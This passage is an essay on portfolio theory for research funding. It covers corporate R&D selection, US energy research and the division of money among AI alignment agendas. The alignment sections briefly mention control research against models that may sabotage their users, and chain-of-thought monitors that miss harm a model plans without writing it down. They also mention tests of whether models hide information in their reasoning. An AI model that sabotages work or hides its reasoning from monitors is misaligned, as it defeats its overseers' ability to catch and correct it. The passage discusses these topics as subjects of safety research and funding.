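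a × xᵢ^ν × wᵢ^(1−ν)

where wᵢ is its share of the money, a is the highest possible output, xᵢ is an unknown success factor between 0 and 1, and ν sets how quickly returns diminish. Without a ranking, the best choice is an equal split. If the investor can rank three companies correctly and ν is 0.5, the best shares are 52, 33 and 15 percent.

Compared with an equal split, these shares raise expected output by only 3 percent if the ranking is correct and lower it by 9 percent if the true order is the reverse. An investor should therefore be fairly confident in a ranking before moving this far from an equal split.

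### Beliefs that exclude almost nothing

If beliefs differ widely, hardly any portfolio dominates another, and every project may be borderline. If three panels ranked 243 portfolios at random, about 19 would be undominated on average. Baker and colleagues were left with 13, so their result is weak evidence of agreement among the panels. With nine random rankings, about 200 would be undominated. Kanyako and colleagues found far fewer, but their nine beliefs overlap because they combine the same three surveys with the same runs of GCAM.

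The result for bio-electricity is more convincing, since 13 portfolios drawn at random would almost never all give it the same funding level. But high funding for bio-electricity costs $16.9 billion, less than middle funding for nuclear power, so it may be in the core partly because it is cheap. The Harvard survey also did not separate bio-electricity from biofuels, and Baker and colleagues assumed that the two shared the money equally.

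Adding another expert's beliefs can reinstate a portfolio that was previously ruled out. In the example with five portfolios, D would no longer be ruled out if a third expert expected a benefit of 15 from D and 10 from B. Supporters of a rejected project could exploit this by finding one expert with an unusual opinion, so a funder should decide whose beliefs to include before calculating which portfolios to rule out.

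Belief dominance also does not protect against a mistake the surveys share, such as underestimating progress in solar power. Kanyako and colleagues suggest adding forecasts based on past data, such as experience curves, as further beliefs. This might correct a shared error, but it would usually also leave more portfolios undominated.

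## How firms and public agencies choose research projects in practice

Organizations that pay for research mostly choose projects in simpler ways than Baker and colleagues did. The best-known evidence on companies comes from *New product portfolio management* (1999), in which the management researchers Robert Cooper, Scott Edgett and Elko Kleinschmidt surveyed 205 American companies about how they chose new products to develop, whether they were satisfied with their methods and how well their portfolios performed.

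### What companies use

Cooper and Edgett, in *Portfolio Management*, give the share of companies that used each method and the share that relied on it most.

| Method | How it works | Companies using it | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ranking | Rank projects by a measure of profit | 77.3% | 40.4% |
| Strategic budgets | Divide the budget among categories, then rank projects within each | 64.8% | 26.6% |
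| Charts | Plot each project, usually by reward and chance of success | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| Scoring | Rate each project on several criteria and add up the weighted ratings | 37.9% | 18.3% |
| Checklists | Require enough "yes" answers to a set of questions | 17.5% | 2.7% |

The last column adds up to 96.3 percent, so fewer than 4 percent of the companies relied mainly on a method outside these five categories. Some may have used an optimizer as part of a financial method, but Cooper and Edgett describe financial methods as ways of rating and ranking projects. Boeing and the semiconductor company that used the efficient frontier were probably unusual.

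The simplest financial method is to rank projects by net present value and fund them in order until the money runs out, but this ignores the chance of failure. A better method ranks them by what Cooper and Edgett call expected commercial value, divided by development cost. Suppose a project costs 5 to develop and has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, the company can spend 10 on a launch that has a 60 percent chance of earning 60. The expected commercial value is 0.5 × (0.6 × 60 − 10) − 5 = 8, or 1.6 per unit of development cost. A smaller project costs 2 to develop and 1 to launch, has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and would earn 8. Its expected commercial value is 3.58, or 1.79 per unit of development cost, so the company should fund it first. Cooper and Edgett report that this rule worked very well in simulations with random sets of projects.

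Scoring models include goals that are hard to express in money. One model rates projects from 1 to 10 on 19 criteria, including patent protection and the size of the technical gap. Projects often end up with similar middling scores, so Cooper and Edgett prefer to have managers rank the projects against one another on each criterion. Kodak ranked projects this way, using a short list of criteria.

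With strategic budgets, managers decide how much to spend on each kind of work before they compare projects. AlliedSignal, later part of Honeywell, used three categories: fundamental research and new technology platforms, new products, and maintenance of existing products. Managers then don't have to compare a long-term research project with a minor product improvement, but they also never check whether the last dollar spent in each category earns the same return, as it should when returns diminish.

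Risk-reward charts look most like Markowitz's framework, because they show both quantities together. At one business of a large chemical company, a chart showed that more than half the spending went to easy projects with small rewards. About a quarter went to projects with low rewards and a low chance of success, although the business wanted to grow rapidly. Some units of 3M drew each project as an ellipse whose size represented the uncertainty of the estimates, and Procter & Gamble calculated a range of values for each project by simulation. Managers can spot an imbalance on such a chart without estimating any covariances. But each point stands for a single project, so the chart doesn't show which projects would fail together.

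### Did financial methods do worse?

Cooper and Edgett compared companies' project portfolios on six measures of performance. Companies that relied mainly on financial methods did worst, with projects that were less valuable, less balanced and less closely tied to the company's strategy. Scoring seemed best for finding valuable projects, while strategic budgets produced portfolios that were balanced and fitted the strategy. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (2001) also reported that the best performers relied more on strategic and scoring methods.

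Managers both described their company's method and rated its portfolio's performance, so those who liked the method may have rated the portfolio too highly. Cooper and colleagues grouped the companies by managers' opinions of their portfolio management, and the group with the most favourable opinions also reported the best portfolios. Rice University's *Executives wildly overestimate financial benefits of strategy planning, research finds* shows how unreliable such judgments can be. In three studies, executives estimated the correlation between strategy planning and financial performance at 0.60 to 0.74 on average, but the measured correlation was 0.12.

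The comparison also can't separate a method's effect from the kind of company that chooses it. A struggling company might turn to strict financial criteria because it is short of money. Some groups were also small. If the percentages apply to all 205 companies, only about 17 relied mainly on charts. Cooper and Edgett mention that the best performers used 2.4 methods on average, but the shares in the table imply the same average for all the companies, so the best performers can't have used many more methods than the rest.

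Cooper and Edgett think financial methods did badly mainly because reliable figures are often missing when a company has to choose. This would be a bigger problem for a mean-variance optimizer, which needs the same figures and the covariances. The survey didn't test an optimizer, so it can't show that one would do worse than scoring.

Later surveys have concentrated on strategy and management. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (2004), in *Benchmarking Best NPD Practices--II*, surveyed 105 American businesses and found that those whose spending followed a strategy for new products were more successful. The best performers also tended to take on more innovative projects and give their teams more resources. Cooper, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies to Improve Portfolio Management of New Products*, studied the subject again for the Innovation Research Interchange, an association of companies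 that do research.

Drug companies have the best data on success rates, so they might be expected to use more quantitative methods. *How Bayer Makes Decisions to Develop New Drugs* describes a structured process for evaluating whether a drug is technically feasible and how large its market might be. Bayer's pharmaceutical division began using decision analysis in the late 1980s, but its biological products unit did its first such project only in 1999. Pharmaceutical Executive's *A Strategic Approach to Pharma R&D Portfolio Planning* (2019), which advocates a more quantitative approach, claims that portfolio reviews at most drug companies are still subjective and focus on the near-term budget.

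### Four plans for every project at SmithKline Beecham

In 1998, Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described in the *Harvard Business Review* a more careful process used at SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that became part of GlaxoSmithKline in 2000. The company had been unhappy with how it divided its development budget, and one manager said, "Figures can't lie, but liars can figure". According to a summary by R&D Today, a research management charity's website, project leaders were competing hard for money for projects that only they fully understood.

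The company required each team to submit four plans: one to continue the project as it was, one to widen or speed up the work with more money, one to reduce the scope, and one to close the project while saving as much as possible of what the team had learned. Teams could then no longer argue as if the only options were full funding and nothing.

Consultants and colleagues helped compile the same information about every project. Analysts used decision trees to produce a high and a low valuation for each project, and the selection panel debated these until everyone was satisfied. An independent group inside the company then chose a portfolio and presented it to the panel, which could discuss the overall mix without reopening the valuations.

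The four plans gave the company estimates of what each project would achieve at different levels of funding, much as Chan and Anadon's experts did for energy research. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a lecture on the case, gives the example of a project leader who complains that a cut will cost the company $10 million. Managers can answer that the same money will earn $15 million in another project. With only one plan per project, they would not have the figures for this comparison.

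R&D Today reports that the teams accepted the process as fair and that the company expected the new portfolio to triple its return on assets. Sharpe and Keelin put the increase in the portfolio's expected value at about $2.6 billion. These gains are projections based on the company's own valuations, and a portfolio chosen for its high estimates will probably contain some overestimated projects. The review should have reduced this error, but only the eventual sales could show by how much. The gains also provide little evidence about Markowitz's method, because they came from moving money to projects with higher expected value, and none of the steps in the summary involves estimating how projects might fail together.

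### How the Department of Energy justified its programmes

A company can compare its projects by expected profit, but the US Department of Energy had no common measure for its research programmes when Chan and Anadon examined its practice in 2016. The department was then spending about $5 billion a year on energy research and basic energy science. It justified its budget requests project by project or office by office, and made little effort to use the same assumptions across them. The law required annual estimates of each programme's benefits, but these did not have to include uncertainty or interactions between technologies.

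Separate estimates can add up to much more than the combined benefit. In the earlier example, a better petrol engine and a better electric car were worth 20 each on their own but only 25 together. If two offices each claimed 20, Congress would see a total of 40. Separate estimates can also add up to too little, since an office that values solar power without better storage will underestimate what the two could achieve together.

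The assumptions often came from anonymous experts in the offices that would receive the money. According to Chan and Anadon, this also eroded trust between the department's experts and Congress. They recommend that an agency evaluate all its programmes in one framework, include uncertainty, make the assumptions easy to change, and let others inspect them. But this openness may lead companies to withhold confidential data that would improve the estimates.

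The US Department of Energy has moved somewhat towards such a framework. Ernest Moniz, who became energy secretary in 2013, wanted the department to get better at analysing policies across programmes. Milford and colleagues wrote in 2021 as if the neglect of uncertainty were in the past, but having a model like the Stochastic Energy Deployment System would not necessarily change how the department divided its money.

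### The word "portfolio" in public funding

Wallace and Rafols find that more and more public agencies describe what they fund as a "research portfolio". An agency can do this without calculating risk. For example, it might chart how much of its malaria research goes to vaccines, drugs and mosquito control, and ask whether the division suits the countries where malaria is common. Wallace and Rafols are more interested in this use of portfolios than in financial returns, because it can show whether research serves society's goals for it. This use is closer to a company's strategic budgets than to Markowitz's method.

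Public agencies still usually score proposals individually and fund the best ones, according to *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies* (Parkkali, 2024), a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland. Most also have little influence on a project after awarding the money. Parkkali cites critics who believe that agencies therefore choose projects that are too safe and keep funding weak ones.

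Parkkali models an agency that chooses each year how much money to commit to new projects. It funds some of them only until a review, then stops the least promising. The agency wants to complete as many exceptional projects as possible while keeping a high probability that the portfolio's total value reaches a target. This limit on risk is called Value-at-Risk. Unlike variance, it penalizes only results below the target.

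Suppose an agency starts ten projects a year, each of which costs 1 a year for five years. After each group of ten has run for two years, the agency spends 1 in total on reviewing it and stops four of the projects. Once the programme is fully under way, it costs 2 × 10 + 3 × 6 + 1 = 39 a year. With the same budget and no reviews, the agency could start only 7.8 projects a year but would complete all of them. Staged funding therefore lets the agency choose from more projects but complete fewer, which is worthwhile only if the reviews are good at identifying the exceptional ones.

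The main source of portfolio risk in the model is the size of projects. Suppose an agency has 10 units of money to spend, each unit yields 1 on average, and the standard deviation of each project's yield equals its average yield. If the yields are independent and normally distributed, ten small projects of equal size have a 6 percent chance of yielding less than 5 in total, while two large ones have a 24 percent chance.

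Parkkali finds that staged funding is important for producing breakthroughs, but that a policy aimed at breakthroughs can produce less research value overall. Staging can also reduce risk for large projects, but it did not for small ones, where using it more made the agency's policy riskier. Parkkali attributes this to the rigidity of the model, which requires the agency to stop the same amount of work every period, even if all the projects look promising.

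These results come from simulations in which the projects' values are independent. Parkkali acknowledges that the projects in a narrowly focused national programme may all depend on the state of one industry. Staging would then work differently, because if one project's review revealed a problem with a shared assumption, the agency could stop them all.

Two studies of real projects offer some support for approaches that do not require the funder to estimate a covariance. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), cited by Parkkali, studied ARPA-E, an American agency for high-risk energy research, and found that the freedom to stop projects or change their budgets and schedules was especially useful when projects were going badly. Klingebiel and Rammer studied 1,500 German companies and found that starting many projects was most beneficial under uncertainty and when companies could abandon some later.

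### Why so few organizations optimize

Companies' avoidance of optimization is most commonly explained by missing data, and few organizations could supply all the inputs that Markowitz's method needs. But missing data did not prevent 77 percent of the companies in the 1999 survey from using financial methods. It may better explain why those methods gave poor results than why companies avoid optimization.

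Politics clearly affected decisions at SmithKline Beecham, where managers themselves complained about it. The company solved at least part of the problem by having others check the estimates and choose the portfolio. A government might not be able to do the same, because members of Congress may want to protect a programme in their district whatever its estimated benefit.

Programme managers' incentive to exaggerate may also play a part. Chan and Anadon did not measure exaggeration at the Department of Energy, but if it is common, it is a good reason to avoid an optimizer that takes managers' figures at face value. In the earlier example of two options with a correlation of 0.9, a manager who overstated the expected return by two percentage points could win the whole budget instead of half.

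Decision makers may also distrust opaque models, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Chan and Anadon developed their recommendations in discussions with analysts familiar with the department, and did not test whether officials would accept a more transparent model. An official would find their method difficult to check without help, because it combines expert surveys with 1,200 runs of an energy model. SmithKline Beecham's process was easier to follow, and its teams accepted it even though some would lose money.

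Organizations may also avoid optimization because they think their estimates are too poor for it to do better than splitting the budget fairly evenly among the stronger projects. The surveys can't distinguish companies that have made this judgment from those that have never considered the question.

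## What return and correlation mean for alignment research

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. Its research agendas each have a method and an account of how that method would reduce the danger from AI. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, describes dozens of them, including these five:

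- Iterative alignment adjusts a model by training it on judgments of its own answers.
- Interpretability examines the computations inside a model to find out how it works.
- Control assumes that a model may be working against its users, and looks for ways to get useful work from it while preventing sabotage.
- Evaluations test what a model can do and whether it deceives people.
- Debate has AI systems argue with each other, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

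### Who pays for the research

The largest funder outside the AI companies is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for the main philanthropic funders, in millions of dollars.

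| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |

These figures are best guesses. The 2025 estimate for Coefficient is $49 million higher than Coefficient's own figure, and the estimate for Longview doubles what Longview had reported by June. Even so, Coefficient probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money, so a mistake in its judgment could affect many agendas at once.

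The UK's Alignment Project is much smaller. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put its total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the institute chose 60 projects from over 800 applications, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. None of these criteria concerns whether projects might fail for the same reason. The institute's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

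The AI companies pay for alignment research mainly by employing their own staff, and lists of grants leave out this spending. Some also support outside work. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, has over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, to a new organization called Resolution, is $160 million.

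### How the work is divided

Funders rarely say how much they spend on each agenda. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* repeats an estimate that 68 percent of the $28 million Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted for technical AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. The estimate is a poor guide to current spending because the $28 million is only a sixth of what Coefficient says it committed that year to a broader category, and its giving has since grown about sixfold.

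Staff numbers give a fuller picture. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 620 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and lists their organizations. Adding up the organizations in each category gives this division:

| Category | Staff |
|---|---|
| Several areas or unclassified | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
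| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 |
| Security | 21 |
| Theory | 12 |
| Control | 11 |
| Everything else | 37 |

The categories are crude. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability staff, and one organization appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader pointed out that the count misses people who work on safety at organizations that don't call themselves safety organizations.

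The biggest uncertainty is whether to count iterative alignment. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work on it, mostly at the AI companies. Counting all of them lowers interpretability's share of the staff from a fifth to about a tenth. Companies would pay for iterative alignment anyway because it improves their products, so a philanthropist can reasonably leave it out when deciding where more money would help.

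The numbers also go out of date quickly. Redwood Research accounted for 10 of the 11 people working on control in 2025, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years.

### The argument for uncorrelated bets

Many of the field's donors are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the movement's online forum, argues that it should spread its money as an investor would. The argument has three premises:

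1. Results compound, because a success brings in more resources for the next round.
2. A total loss ends the process, so even a small chance of one in each round matters in the long run.
3. Bets that look different may share a hidden weakness. If all donors rely on the same charity evaluator, for example, they will all repeat its mistakes.

The post illustrates the first two with an investor who can buy two unrelated shares. Each year, one has a 95 percent chance of growing tenfold and otherwise becomes worthless, while the other is equally likely to double or stay the same. An investor who always puts everything into the first share has a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after 100 years.

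One reader objected that most charitable grants benefit other people and don't bring in more money for grants, so the movement should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Another replied that people and reputation do compound. This reply fits grants that train researchers or build organizations, but is less convincing for a grant meant to make a dangerous AI system safer.

Compounding also justifies less diversification than the example suggests. An investor in the example who reinvests everything and wants the fastest long-run growth would put about 94 percent into the risky share each year, because it has the higher expected return, and 6 percent into the safe one to prevent ruin.

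A newer version of the argument applies specifically to AI safety and doesn't depend on compounding. It starts with the variety of dangers: an AI system might pursue harmful goals, a government might use AI to seize power, or a race between countries might end in war. No single kind of research can prevent all of these, which is a good reason to fund several. That reason isn't about correlation, because it would be just as good if the projects always succeeded or failed together.

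The next premise is that funders can't tell which approach is best, because the field changes quickly and results arrive late. They should therefore fund many small experiments and expand those that do well. Supporters of this strategy also expect advanced AI to arrive soon, which weakens their case because it leaves less time to learn from the experiments and move the money. Coefficient Giving responds to the uncertainty about timing by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years while the others hedge across earlier and later dates.

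Supporters also say that money is now so plentiful that missing a good approach is worse than funding a bad one. However, Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Funding another approach therefore still takes up grantmakers' and researchers' time. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) suggests giving part-time grantmakers some of the money to distribute. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, because each grantmaker knows only part of the field. This argument for spreading decisions among more people relies on diminishing returns.

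The argument resembles Markowitz's only if different approaches fail independently, which is the premise with the least evidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far seven alignment techniques share seven failure modes, conditions that may cause a technique to fail. It compares them because AI developers increasingly hope to stay safe by combining several techniques, which helps little if they all fail together.

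### What the return would be

Nobody appears to have published a mean-variance model for dividing money between alignment agendas. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) comes closest, but it is about where extra computing power for safety research should come from. A company could take it from its customers or from capability research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Taking it from capability research is more attractive if much of the progress in safety needs no dedicated computing power, because slower capability research leaves more time for that progress.

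*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) observes that foundations, governments and companies fund alignment projects without measuring how closely the work correlates with advances in capabilities. This differs from the correlation between two agendas' chances of success, but it affects the return. Interpretability research, for instance, might help people construct jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safety rules) as well as detect them. The return on an agenda can therefore be negative. A reader of the Shallow Review made a similar complaint about control, arguing that it increases the danger by making early warnings less likely.

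The natural measure of return is how much a research agenda reduces the probability of a catastrophe per unit of money. This reduction can't be observed even afterwards, since a world that avoids a catastrophe might have avoided it without the research.

This measure also removes the usual reason for disliking variance. Suppose one portfolio is certain to leave a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, while another is equally likely to leave no risk or a 20 percent risk. The overall risk is 10 percent either way, so a funder who only wants to prevent catastrophe should be indifferent between them, but Markowitz's formula would favour the first. Funders may still dislike variance for other reasons. *Most donors get risk wrong* suggests that donors avoid risky grants largely because a failed grant is embarrassing and hard to explain.

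As in energy research, correlation can still matter to a funder who ignores variance, depending on how the agendas combine.

**Each agenda removes some risk.** Suppose three separate dangers each add 10 percentage points to the risk, and three agendas each have a 50 percent chance of eliminating a different one. The expected reduction is 15 points whether or not the agendas tend to succeed together, so the funder can add up the expected returns and ignore the correlations.

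The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Fully achieving either goal would prevent these actions, so a funder should maximize the chance of achieving at least one, as governments did when they needed a COVID-19 vaccine.

To deal with a dangerous model, a company might need an evaluation that exposes the problem, controls that contain the model, and a training method that corrects it. If any one of these is missing, the other two may be of little use.

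Alignment research probably combines problems that must all be solved with agendas that are alternative ways to solve the same problem. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists core problems of alignment and the number of agendas that address each one. It counts 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. Suppose both problems must be solved, one success is enough for each, and every agenda independently has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance of solving both is then 43 percent, but it would be 63 percent if the same 30 agendas were split evenly. The total number of agendas therefore isn't enough to judge whether a portfolio is diversified. The example doesn't show that corrigibility needs more money, because the agendas differ greatly in size and some address several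 problems.

### Three agendas and one assumption

Suppose a funder supports three agendas, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 87.5 percent, and the chance that all three succeed is 12.5 percent. Now suppose all three depend on an assumption that has a 60 percent chance of being true, and are otherwise independent. Each agenda then has an 83 percent chance of success (0.5/0.6) if the assumption is true, and fails if it is false. The chance of at least one success falls to about 60 percent (0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³)), and the chance that all three succeed rises to about 35 percent (0.6 × (5/6)³).

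| Three agendas | Expected successes | Variance of the number of successes | At least one succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 | 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Sharing one assumption | 1.5 | 1.75 | 59.7% | 34.7% |
| Always succeed or fail together | 1.5 | 2.25 | 50% | 50% |

Correlation hurts a funder who needs only one success and helps a funder who needs all three, as with the rival car technologies and the space mission. A mean-variance optimizer would penalize correlation in every case, which is correct only when one success is enough.

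The same numbers affect which agenda to add. Suppose the funder already supports two agendas that share the assumption and needs at least one to succeed. Adding a third that shares it would raise the chance of that from 58.3 to 59.7 percent. Adding an agenda that doesn't depend on the assumption would raise it more, even if that agenda had only a 4 percent chance of success. If the funder instead needs all three to succeed, the independent agenda is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 83 percent.

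The argument for uncorrelated bets assumes that one success is enough, or at least that a few successes bring most of the benefit. A funder therefore has to decide how the benefits of different agendas combine before it can judge whether to fund an unusual approach with poor prospects.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Several agendas already rely on the assumption that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning many language models write out before they answer, shows how it reaches its answers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes one of these, chain-of-thought monitoring, which involves checking this text for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. If a model can plan something harmful without writing it down, the monitor will miss it.

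Control researchers can use the same text to catch sabotage, and evaluators can use it to judge whether a model misled them on purpose. The UK project's grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supports the design of a related system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in natural language to keep the reasoning transparent, which works only if the text expresses the reasoning that matters.

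Chain-of-thought monitoring would lose most of its value if the assumption were false, but a control system could still check a model's actions. Suppose monitoring has an 83 percent chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false, while control has a 60 percent chance if it is true and 35 percent if it is false. If the assumption has a 60 percent chance of being true, each agenda has a 50 percent chance of success overall. Their correlation is 0.2, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 70 percent. If control depended on the assumption as much as monitoring does, the correlation would be 0.67 and the chance of at least one success would be 58 percent.

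A funder could protect itself against the failure of this assumption by also supporting other agendas. Some researchers try to detect lies from a model's internal activity, which doesn't require its written reasoning to be honest. Others test whether models can hide information in their written reasoning. These tests may not make any system safer by themselves, but a funder can use them to decide when to move its money.

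Suppose the funder with three dependent agendas could learn whether the assumption was true before spending anything. If it was false, the funder could switch to three independent agendas, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success would rise from 60 to 79 percent. A real test would be less conclusive and would take time, so the gain would be smaller.

Many interpretability methods share a different assumption, that future AI systems will run on the same kind of computation as today's. Supporters of one agenda in the Shallow Review, high-actuation spaces, expect that tools such as probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, and steering, which alters it, won't transfer to systems built differently. The review lists sparse coding, activation engineering and the monitoring of internal concepts as separate agendas. A funder that supported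 all three might think it had diversified, but a change in how AI systems are built could make all of them obsolete.

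## Splitting a budget between alignment agendas with guessed inputs

Small errors in the inputs change an optimized portfolio most when the options are similar, as when a funder chooses between two interpretability agendas that rest on the same assumption. The earlier formula for two similar options shows how accurate the funder's estimates would have to be. Nobody has measured the expected return, variance or correlation of any alignment agenda, so every input in the calculation below is invented.

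### Two agendas, one slightly better

Suppose that the returns of two agendas, A and B, have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of 0.9, and that λs² is 0.2, as in the earlier example. One agenda's expected return is 0.02 higher than the other's, but the funder doesn't know which.

Apart from terms that don't depend on w, putting a share w of the budget into the better agenda is worth

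0.02w + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) × w(1 − w)

The payoff is 0.02 if the better agenda gets the whole budget, 0.015 for an even split and 0 if the worse agenda gets everything. Compared with the best choice, backing only the wrong agenda loses 0.02, while an even split loses 0.005 whichever agenda is better. If the funder's ranking is right with probability q, giving everything to the favourite loses 0.02(1 − q) on average, so it beats an even split only if q is above 75 percent.

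If the agendas are uncorrelated, the best shares are 55 percent for the better one and 45 percent for the other. A funder who tilts the budget this way loses 0.002 if the ranking is wrong, while an even split loses 0.0005 either way. These losses are a tenth as large as those for correlated agendas, but tilting still has the lower expected loss only if the ranking has more than a three in four chance of being right.

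The threshold stays the same because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best share. The best share depends on whether A or B is better, and an even split lies halfway between the two possibilities. A funder who tilts towards the wrong agenda is twice as far from the best share as one who splits evenly, and so loses four times as much.

A funder can also choose a share between these two. If the ranking is right with probability q, the funder should expect a difference of only 0.02(2q − 1), and at a correlation of 0.9 the best share for the favourite is q. The table gives average losses at that correlation, in thousandths.

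| Chance that the ranking is right | Everything to the favourite | Even split | Share equal to that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 60% | 8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 90% | 2 | 5 | 1.8 |

A funder who is right 60 percent of the time gains almost nothing over an even split, even with the ideal share.

If one of five agendas is better than the rest by 0.02, backing the favourite beats an even split when the funder picks the best agenda more than 60 percent of the time. This threshold is lower but harder to reach, since a random guess would be right only 20 percent of the time.

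### When the size of the difference is unknown

Suppose the funder still acts as if the difference were 0.02, but it is really d. Backing the favourite then beats an even split only if

q > 1/2 + 0.005/d

To match the even split, the ranking has to be right 60 percent of the time if d is 0.05, and 55 percent of the time if d is 0.10. If d is 0.01, even a perfect ranking only matches the even split. Since favourites tend to be overestimated, the real difference is probably smaller than the funder thinks.

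If d varies and the ranking is equally accurate for large and small differences, only the average of d matters. Rankings are probably more accurate when the difference is large, which helps the funder. Suppose d is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.035, and the ranking is right 55 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second. The ranking is right only 67.5 percent of the time overall, but backing the favourite is slightly better than splitting.

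For a funder who cares only about the probability of a catastrophe, λ is zero, and any ranking better than a coin flip would justify backing the favourite. But diminishing returns can raise the required accuracy again. If the return on each agenda falls steadily by 0.02 as its share rises from zero to the whole budget, the calculation is the same as at a correlation of 0.9, and the funder again has to be right three times in four.

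### What researchers think of the agendas

In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through posts on two online forums. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions and theoretical work the least promising. They also doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well.

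The respondents were good at predicting how the community as a whole would rank the directions, so the prevailing opinion may have shaped their own answers. AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick and easy to measure. The company pursues neglected approaches, so it has a stake in this explanation.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked more specific questions. Their 53 experts rated areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on whether an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25. The variance in the table is the average of the two ratings' variances.

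| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10 million | Promise | Most ratings on either question | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 | 0.47 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 | 0.29 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 8 | 0.44 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.1 | 12 | 2.80 |
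| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 7 | 2.56 |

Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts and computations inside a model, ranked 60th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Testing and applying interpretability methods ranked in the top 15. How highly interpretability ranks therefore depends on how a funder defines the agenda.

The seven importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis had a variance of 2.95, the same as two 5s, three 4s and two 1s would have. Their average is 0.49 below that of verifiable architectures, but the standard error of this difference is about 0.8, so the survey doesn't show which of the two the wider field considers more important. The experts agreed more about the areas they rated highly, partly because an average close to 5 leaves little room for disagreement.

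O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and got answers from about a tenth. They started with people who were first author on papers they had cited as examples of each area, and asked respondents to rate only areas they knew well. Many were therefore probably judging their own speciality. The questions specified an amount of money, which makes the answers more useful to a funder than general enthusiasm. But the ratings are neither probabilities nor returns, so nobody can calculate the difference D from them.

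Asking more people helps only if their mistakes differ. If five reviewers are each right 64 percent of the time, their majority vote will be right 75 percent of the time if they err independently, but only 64 percent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Reviewers who share a general view of AI may also share errors. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A funder who consults only one group may get a confident ranking of two agendas that the other group would reverse. Belief dominance would then rule out neither agenda.

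### How often experts pick the better idea

The closest test of such rankings concerns individual methods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language-processing researchers which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers covered each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The majority of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 percent).

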